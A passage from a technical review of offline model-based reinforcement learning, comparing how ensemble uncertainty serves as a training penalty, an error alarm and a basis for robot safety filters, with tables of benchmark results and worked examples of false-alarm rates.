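| random | 0.134 / 31.3 | 0.146 / 17.5 | 0.217 / 32.0 |
| medium | 0.056 / 67.0 | 0.117 / 33.1 | 0.233 / 14.1 |
| medium-replay | 0.065 / 70.6 | 0.120 / 33.2 | 0.190 / 29.0 |
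| medium-expert | 0.059 / 64.2 | – | 0.227 / 32.1 |

The autoregressive model was the best calibrated on all four datasets and scored best on three. The ensemble overestimated its errors, whereas the ensembles on the four-legged robot badly underestimated theirs. Benechehab and colleagues suggest that each member's predicted variance was already about right, so adding the disagreement between members made the total variance too large.

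Of the model properties tested, KS and the likelihood ratio best predicted the score of a model's policy. The likelihood ratio compares the probability that the model gives to the true outcomes with that of a simple baseline. On the medium dataset, both measures ranked the models in the same order as the scores (ρ = 1), but with only three types of model, a ranking would match by chance one time in six. On the random dataset, the worst-calibrated model had the highest score, though only by 0.7 points.

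Accuracy over longer forecasts was a poor predictor of policy performance. On the random dataset, the autoregressive model explained about 50% of the variance in the true state ten steps ahead, compared with 94% for the ensemble, yet policies trained with the two models scored about the same. Benechehab and colleagues suggest that only one-step errors affect SAC, because it learns from single transitions. This is consistent with MOPO's bound, which depends on the new error at each step.

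The experiment does not show that calibration caused the better scores. If an ensemble overestimates all its errors by the same factor, a smaller λ corrects for this, and the search included values of λ from 0.1 to 25. The autoregressive model may have helped mainly by simulating more realistic states. Its best policies also used 100-step rollouts on three of the four datasets, while the ensemble's best policies used 5 or 50 steps. The longer rollouts may have reduced the edge-of-reach problem.

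The ensemble in this comparison was also weak, scoring 14.1 on Hopper medium, where MOBILE's penalised ensemble scores 106.6. The study covers only one robot with three seeds, and it used real returns to choose the best policy from training. The results give some reason to try autoregressive models, but they don't show that a single one beats a well-tuned ensemble.

### Using many models without a penalty

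Bayesian methods treat the ensemble as a set of possible environments and train a policy to do well on average across them. In the two-lever game where the logged policy had only pulled one lever, a heavy penalty makes the agent always pull that lever. NEUBAY's agent remembers what happens after deployment, so it can try the unknown lever briefly and then keep pulling the better one. It earns slightly less than the cautious agent if the unknown lever is worse, and much more if it is better. To get this advantage, the agent has to try an unfamiliar action in the real environment, and the researchers suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

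Memory contributed less on the robot tasks. A version of NEUBAY given only the current state scored 75.8 on D4RL, compared with 80.1 for the full method. On NeoRL it scored slightly higher than the full method, 66.8 to 64.7.

*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang et al., 2026) presents PSPO, which draws simulated transitions from ten models and weights some models more than others. For each model T, PSPO computes F(T), the average squared difference between the current value Q(s, a) and the value that the model implies, r + γV(s′). The models start with equal weights, and PSPO then makes each model's weight proportional to exp(−βF(T)), with β = 1 in the main experiments. If there were only two models, with F = 1 and F = 3, the first would get about 88% of the weight.

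PSPO's score rewards a model for agreeing with the current value function and doesn't compare the model's predictions with logged outcomes, so a model could gain weight by sharing the value function's mistakes. The weights can also become very uneven. On three HalfCheetah datasets, PSPO relied on the equivalent of one or two of its ten models, compared with three to seven on Hopper.

Lin and colleagues call PSPO "pessimism-free", and its models predicted higher returns than the policies earned. But PSPO still has a safeguard: it penalises the policy for departing from a reference policy based on the logged behaviour. Removing this penalty lowered the score on all 18 datasets, by 5% to 79%. Giving every model equal weight also lowered every score, by up to 68%.

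PSPO averaged 91.2 on the 18 datasets, compared with 88.2 for the strongest baseline. The paper reports a one-sided p-value of 0.029 for this difference, which would be about 0.06 in a two-sided test.

The next table compares the average scores on the twelve D4RL datasets that most of these papers share:

| Method | How it guards against errors | Average |
|---|---|---|
| MOPO | penalty on predicted spread | 70.3 |
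| RAVL | lowest of several value estimates | 77.3 |
| MOBILE | penalty on disagreement between implied values | 80.0 |
| NEUBAY | ends long rollouts when models disagree | 80.1 |
| SUMO | penalty on distance from the data | 81.5 |
| VIPO | penalty on inconsistency in the value function | 83.6 |
| PSPO | weighted models, policy kept near a reference | 84.0 |

Apart from MOPO, all the methods score within 7 points of each other, and those with a penalty do no better as a group than those without. The scores come from different papers with different amounts of tuning, so small gaps mean little. Penalised methods still do clearly better on some harder tasks. On the D4RL tasks where a four-legged robot navigates a maze, NEUBAY averages 28.8 and the best conservative model-based method averages 64.9. Adding an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY lowered its maze scores, so something other than the penalty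 must explain this gap.

A Bayesian method can also be pessimistic without an explicit penalty. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026) introduces PhyB, which estimates the value of the next state under each model, keeps the models with the lowest values, and gives the most weight to the lowest. Suppose three models imply values of 80, 100 and 120. If PhyB keeps the lower two and weights 80 at 73% and 100 at 27%, it uses a value of about 85 instead of the average of 100. When the models predict different next states but imply the same value, PhyB does not lower its estimate.

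The paper reports state-of-the-art results on D4RL. It guarantees that the estimated return is a lower bound on the real return, assuming the true dynamics are almost certainly among the ensemble's models. The paper describes this assumption as easy to satisfy with enough data and a large pool of models. That seems optimistic for neural networks trained on the same data, since they can all make the same mistake.

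## Using ensemble uncertainty as an alarm against unsafe extrapolation

On the simulated robots, ensemble uncertainty detects large model errors well, since badly wrong predictions usually have higher uncertainty than ordinary ones. But when dangerous steps are rare, most alarms are false. The uncertainty can also stay low in unfamiliar states or after the environment changes. Penalties based on it have helped train policies that make real robots walk, but the evidence does not support using it as the only safeguard while a machine is operating.

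### Detecting spikes in model error

Because errors along a rollout come in sudden spikes, Lu and colleagues also tested each measure as a yes-or-no detector. They used the exploitative-policy rollouts they had replayed in the simulator and counted a step as an event if its error was above the 90th, 95th or 99th percentile. A good measure should give these events higher uncertainty than other steps.

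They scored the measures with two statistics. The first, AUC, is the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen event has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen ordinary step, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Average precision depends on how many of the alarms are real. To compute it, we sort the steps from most to least uncertain. For each event, we take the share of steps up to and including it that are events, and then we average these shares. If two events rank first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, so the average precision is 0.75. Ranking the steps at random gives an average precision of about the share of all steps that are events.

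The table gives results for ensemble variance, averaged over the HalfCheetah and Hopper datasets. In the last column, the event is instead a state and action far from the data.

| Steps counted as events | Average precision from guessing | Large model error (AUC / average precision) | Far from the data (AUC / average precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| top 10% | 0.10 | 0.90 / 0.56 | 0.78 / 0.35 |
| top 5% | 0.05 | 0.91 / 0.42 | 0.82 / 0.29 |
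| top 1% | 0.01 | 0.93 / 0.27 | 0.89 / 0.16 |

As model-error events get rarer, AUC rises slightly but average precision halves. AUC compares one event with one ordinary step at a time, so unlike average precision, it doesn't depend on how many ordinary steps there are. Each event is outnumbered by nine ordinary steps at the 90th percentile and by 99 at the 99th, so even a low rate of false alarms produces more false alarms than real ones. The detector still improves relative to guessing, with an average precision about 6 times the baseline at the 90th percentile and 27 times at the 99th.

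The measures in MOPO and MOReL did almost as well on AUC, but MOPO's average precision on the rarest events was only 0.20. Log-likelihood variance and leave-one-out KL were again much weaker, with AUCs of 0.66 and 0.59 at the 90th percentile.

Both statistics depend only on the order of the uncertainties, so a user can't set the alarm's threshold from them. An event in this test is also only an error that is large compared with the same model's other errors. The largest 1% of a very accurate model's errors might be harmless, while many of a poor model's errors below the 90th percentile might be enough to make Hopper fall.

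### How many alarms are false

Suppose a robot takes 10,000 steps, of which 100 are dangerous. An alarm catches 80% of the dangerous steps and wrongly goes off on 10% of the others. It gives 80 true alarms and 990 false ones, so about 7% of its alarms are true, and it misses 20 dangerous steps.

The numbers are invented, but they are close to what Lu and colleagues measured. If the uncertainties of dangerous and ordinary steps follow two Gaussians of equal width after suitable rescaling, this alarm has an AUC of 0.93, the same as ensemble variance on the rarest events. Under that assumption, we can also work out what a stricter threshold would do:

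| False-alarm rate on ordinary steps | Dangerous steps caught | Dangerous steps missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 20 | 990 | 7% |
| 1% | 42 | 58 | 99 | 30% |

A false alarm during training in a learned model wastes a little simulated experience, but on a real machine it interrupts the work. ANYmal D, the four-legged robot in the calibration tests, takes 50 steps per second, so 990 false alarms in 10,000 steps (200 seconds) would average about five per second. They would probably cluster, because neighbouring steps are similar, but an operator would still soon learn to ignore them.

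### Wrong predictions and unfamiliar states

The survey *World Models* (2026) gives the usual interpretation of ensemble disagreement, that a high value means the model is extrapolating beyond its training data. Lu and colleagues tested a similar idea by measuring the distance from each imagined state-action pair to the nearest logged pair and counting the largest distances as events.

All the better-performing measures detected steps far from the training data less reliably than model errors. At the 90th percentile, ensemble variance had an AUC of 0.78 for distance and 0.90 for error. The gap was smaller for the most distant 1% of steps, so ensemble variance does respond to extreme unfamiliarity. But at more moderate distances, an ensemble's uncertainty can be low even in a situation unlike anything in its data.

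Lu and colleagues connect this to feature collapse, in which a network gives very different inputs nearly the same internal representation. If an extreme lean and an ordinary one get almost the same representation, the later layers will produce similar outputs for both, and the ensemble members may well agree.

If an ensemble is confident far from the data and its predictions there are accurate, the policy can learn from situations outside the data. Lu and colleagues suggest that this may explain much of the success of model-based methods, since methods that penalise every departure from the logged actions lose this advantage.

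However, low uncertainty far from the data is a problem if the policy is meant to stay close to the data. Suppose a turbine's log covers speeds up to 3,000 revolutions per minute, and all the models correctly predict its temperature and power at 3,500. The uncertainty is low, so an uncertainty penalty won't discourage the higher speed. But if the log contains no measurements of blade wear, the models can't predict that the blades will crack. An operator without a simulator also can't tell which confident predictions far from the data are right. Keeping the policy close to the data therefore requires a separate measure of distance.

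Learned models can also make a dangerous situation look familiar. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a simulated car that must avoid two zones. The model's training images never showed the car inside one of these zones. When the model simulated driving into that zone, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. The predicted state looked normal, so checking that state alone would have missed the error. Seo and colleagues therefore measure the uncertainty of the whole transition, including the state and action that led to the prediction.

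### Stopping a rollout or penalising a step

Lu and colleagues suggest penalising individual steps without ending the rollout, because a rollout can recover after a spike. If a 50-step rollout has a spike at step 10, stopping there discards 40 steps, many of which may be accurate. False alarms also end rollouts early. If each ordinary step has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, only about one 50-step rollout in 200 will reach the end. With a 1% chance, about 60% of rollouts will.

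Continuing after a spike is also risky. Lu and colleagues observed that stretches far from the data tended to follow a spike in model error. The penalty at the spike has to outweigh everything the policy then gains in states the real robot would not have reached. If the penalty is 10 points and each of the next 40 steps earns 6 points instead of 3, the policy still scores 110 points more than it would have without the spike.

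One version of Pan and colleagues' method removes only the uncertain transition and keeps the later ones. This leaves no stored transition linking the earlier steps to the later rewards. But the network then has to extrapolate the removed action's value, and its estimate may be too high.

A real robot that acts on a bad prediction may fall before anyone notices the error, and it may not be able to recover. An alarm therefore has to go off before the robot acts, early enough to block the action or hand control to a fallback.

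### Policies that train against the alarm

If we split the simulated return into the true return and the model's error in the policy's favour, training with a penalty maximises

true return + favourable error − λ × uncertainty.

A policy can raise this total by finding better actions, or by finding actions where the favourable error is larger than the penalty. In the second case, the model is too optimistic and the ensemble's uncertainty is too low to reflect it.

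Even if few of the steps that an alarm lets through on ordinary data are dangerous, a policy may choose those few often. In the earlier example, the alarm stayed silent on 20 dangerous steps and 8,910 ordinary ones, so only 0.2% of the silent steps were dangerous. But suppose the model predicts a reward of 10 for five of those 20 and at most 3 for every other silent step. A policy that maximises its immediate reward without setting off the alarm will choose those five dangerous steps whenever it can.

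A test on ordinary data can therefore overstate how well an alarm protects. The weaker correlations on HalfCheetah's exploitative rollouts fit this argument, but they don't measure the effect, because those policies were trained without a penalty. In practice, training may never lead a policy to the alarm's worst gaps.

*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) warns that a policy trained in a learned model for safety instead of reward can still exploit the model's errors and overestimate how safe it is. The paper adds epistemic uncertainty to the safety margin to discourage this, but the safety policy then trains against that uncertainty measure too.

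A better test would replay the finished policy's rollouts in a reference simulator, where one exists. Researchers would need to repeat the test after every retraining, because a new policy may expose different gaps. They could also train a policy specifically to expose these gaps.

### Penalised policies on real robots

The strongest case for relying on ensemble uncertainty comes from robot hardware. In their RWM-U paper, *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) trained walking policies for ANYmal D and the Unitree G1 humanoid. They trained the policies entirely inside the learned model, using 100-step rollouts with a penalty on ensemble disagreement.

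With a penalty weight of λ = 0.2, the real robots had unstable gaits and collided frequently, even though the policy had earned high rewards in the model. Raising λ to 1 prevented these failures, and the robots walked stably. With λ = 2, they stood still or made small, ineffective movements.

However, the useful range was narrow. Li and colleagues found weights of 0.5 or less too weak and weights of 2 or more too strong. Because RWM-U's disagreement is much smaller than its errors, a weight of 1 has no special meaning and may not suit another ensemble. Finding the right weight on a real robot may require running policies that collide.

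Li and colleagues also varied the mixture of simulated and real data for ANYmal D. On the real robot, the policies achieved these scores:

| Simulated transitions | Real transitions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 800,000 | 200,000 | 0.91 |
| 600,000 | 400,000 | 0.78 |
| 400,000 | 600,000 | 0.59 |

The policy that collected the data scored 0.79. A policy trained online in a carefully tuned simulator, without a learned model, scored 0.88, slightly less than the best offline policy.

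With larger shares of real data, the scores fell and the robot failed more often. Li and colleagues attribute this to a lack of risky but informative behaviour, such as failures, in the real recordings, which fits the poor results of penalised methods on other narrow datasets. This is also a problem for any alarm, because data that are safe to collect contain few examples of danger. Li and colleagues' explanation is uncertain, though, because the paper describes collecting only about 200,000 real transitions in total and doesn't make clear where the 400,000 and 600,000 came from. If the larger sets repeated the same recordings, the loss of simulated data could explain much of the decline.

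ANYmal D had other protections besides the ensemble. While it collected data, a program kept it inside a rectangular boundary. The program drew a random walking command, calculated where the robot would end up, and drew another command if that point was outside. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it sent the robot back towards the centre. An operator could also re-centre the boundary with a joystick. Li and colleagues say they also ended simulated rollouts at failures and deployed only policies they had validated under changed conditions.

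These results support using disagreement as a penalty during training, but they don't show whether it could have warned of a fall while the robot was walking. The scores are also averages, so a policy can score well and still fall occasionally.

### Safety filters built on ensembles

A safety filter does work while the robot is running. It checks each action that a policy proposes and replaces the action if it looks unsafe. Seo and colleagues' filter, UNISafe, scores each predicted state by

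margin = min(ℓ, κ(ε − u)),

where ℓ is negative for failures the model recognises, u is the ensemble's uncertainty, ε is the alarm threshold and κ is a positive scaling factor. The margin is negative if the model predicts a known failure or if the uncertainty is above the threshold. From these margins, UNISafe learns how close the robot will come to failure even if it acts as safely as possible. If an action leaves too little room, a fallback policy takes over.

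Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on three camera-based tasks, in simulation and on a real robot arm. In one task, a person steered the arm in a game of Jenga while the filter prevented moves that could topple the tower. They report that the filter detected potential dangers in advance and reliably proposed safe, familiar actions.

Conformal prediction on held-out data sets the threshold ε. It can ensure, for example, that at least 95% of familiar transitions stay below ε, if new runs come from the same source as the calibration runs. This limits false alarms but not missed dangers, because the calibration data contain no examples of dangerous transitions.

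UNISafe measures uncertainty as the entropy of the ensemble's combined prediction minus the average entropy of its members' separate predictions. This difference is zero whenever all the members make the same prediction, even if that prediction is wrong. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a similar limitation because it relies on its model's predictions wherever the epistemic uncertainty is below a threshold.

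In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) show how low ensemble uncertainty can lead to an accident. They trained a model on 1,500 trajectories of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The ensemble's uncertainty stayed low throughout the zone because the car's positions and headings there were similar to those in the training data. UNISafe and the other filters they tested did not react strongly enough, and the car hit an obstacle.

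Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each prediction with what the robot observes one step later. When recent errors are large, the filter considers a wider range of possible states around the next prediction and judges the action by the worst of them. The error rose as soon as the car entered the slippery zone, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle. They also report significantly fewer failures than with existing filters in other simulated and hardware tests.

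This approach can detect errors that all the ensemble members share, but only after the first bad prediction, which may be too late if one step can cause harm. The paper's guarantee concerns how often the error exceeds the range the filter considers, and it requires the new run to be exchangeable with the calibration runs. A floor that has become slippery breaks this assumption, so the filter's success in the slippery zone is an experimental result that the theorem doesn't cover.

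Another design uses a control barrier function h, which is positive in safe states and zero at the limit. The filter requires h to keep at least a fixed share of its value at each step, so the robot must slow its approach as it nears the limit. *CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) combines this rule with an ensemble trained offline and subtracts a margin proportional to the ensemble's predicted noise.

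Suppose the speed limit is 3 metres per second, h is the limit minus the speed, and h must keep at least half its value from one step to the next. At 2.8 metres per second, h is 0.2, so the next speed can be at most 2.9. The model predicts 2.85 with a standard deviation of 0.04. With a margin of two standard deviations, the filter uses a speed of 2.93, which is above 2.9, so it changes the action. If the standard deviation were seven times too small, the filter would use 2.86 and allow the action. This kind of barrier therefore needs uncertainties that are the right size, not just correctly ranked.

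In simulated tests with speed limits for Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah, CAPSULE broke the limits less often than the methods it was compared with, but it still broke them sometimes. The filter allows some violation of its rule when no available action satisfies the rule. Narava and colleagues did not test whether the margin covered the model's real errors. The margin averages the noise that each ensemble member predicts and leaves out disagreement between members. In the earlier example of three models that disagree, this average is 0.17, while the ensemble standard deviation is 0.47.

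### What each use needs

Ensemble uncertainty is most useful as a penalty during training, provided that someone tests the finished policy under supervision before relying on it. On a running robot, it can reasonably trigger minor precautions, such as slowing down or saving data for review, because a false alarm does little harm. Using it to block actions is promising but needs more safeguards against dangers it misses.

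Any alarm on a running robot needs calibration data from the conditions in which the robot will work. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* recommends this even for uses that depend only on the ranking. The calibration data must also be separate from the training data. In the models that Singh rebuilt, the ratio of error to spread over 100 steps was about a third lower on training episodes than on unseen ones, so using training data would make an ensemble look better calibrated than it is.

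Ordinary runs are enough to estimate the false-alarm rate, but estimating the fraction of dangerous events the alarm catches requires data from such events. The margin of error is about 8 percentage points if the alarm catches 80 out of 100 independent events, and about 25 if it catches 8 out of 10. Few people would let an expensive robot fall 100 times, so part of this evidence will have to come from a simulator.

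A filter that blocks actions also needs a limit that doesn't depend on the learned model, such as a speed cap in the motor controller or the boundary around ANYmal D. UNISafe's fallback policy doesn't provide such a limit, because it was trained in the same model that the filter uses to estimate danger. If that model wrongly predicts that a push is harmless, the filter may allow the push and the fallback may even choose it.

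A person with a stop button can respond to hazards that nobody anticipated, but only if there is time to react. At 50 steps per second, someone who takes one second to react is 50 steps late. A stop button therefore suits hazards that develop slowly and machines that can pause safely. The person also has to watch the robot as well as the alarm, because in a case like the slippery zone the alarm may never go off.
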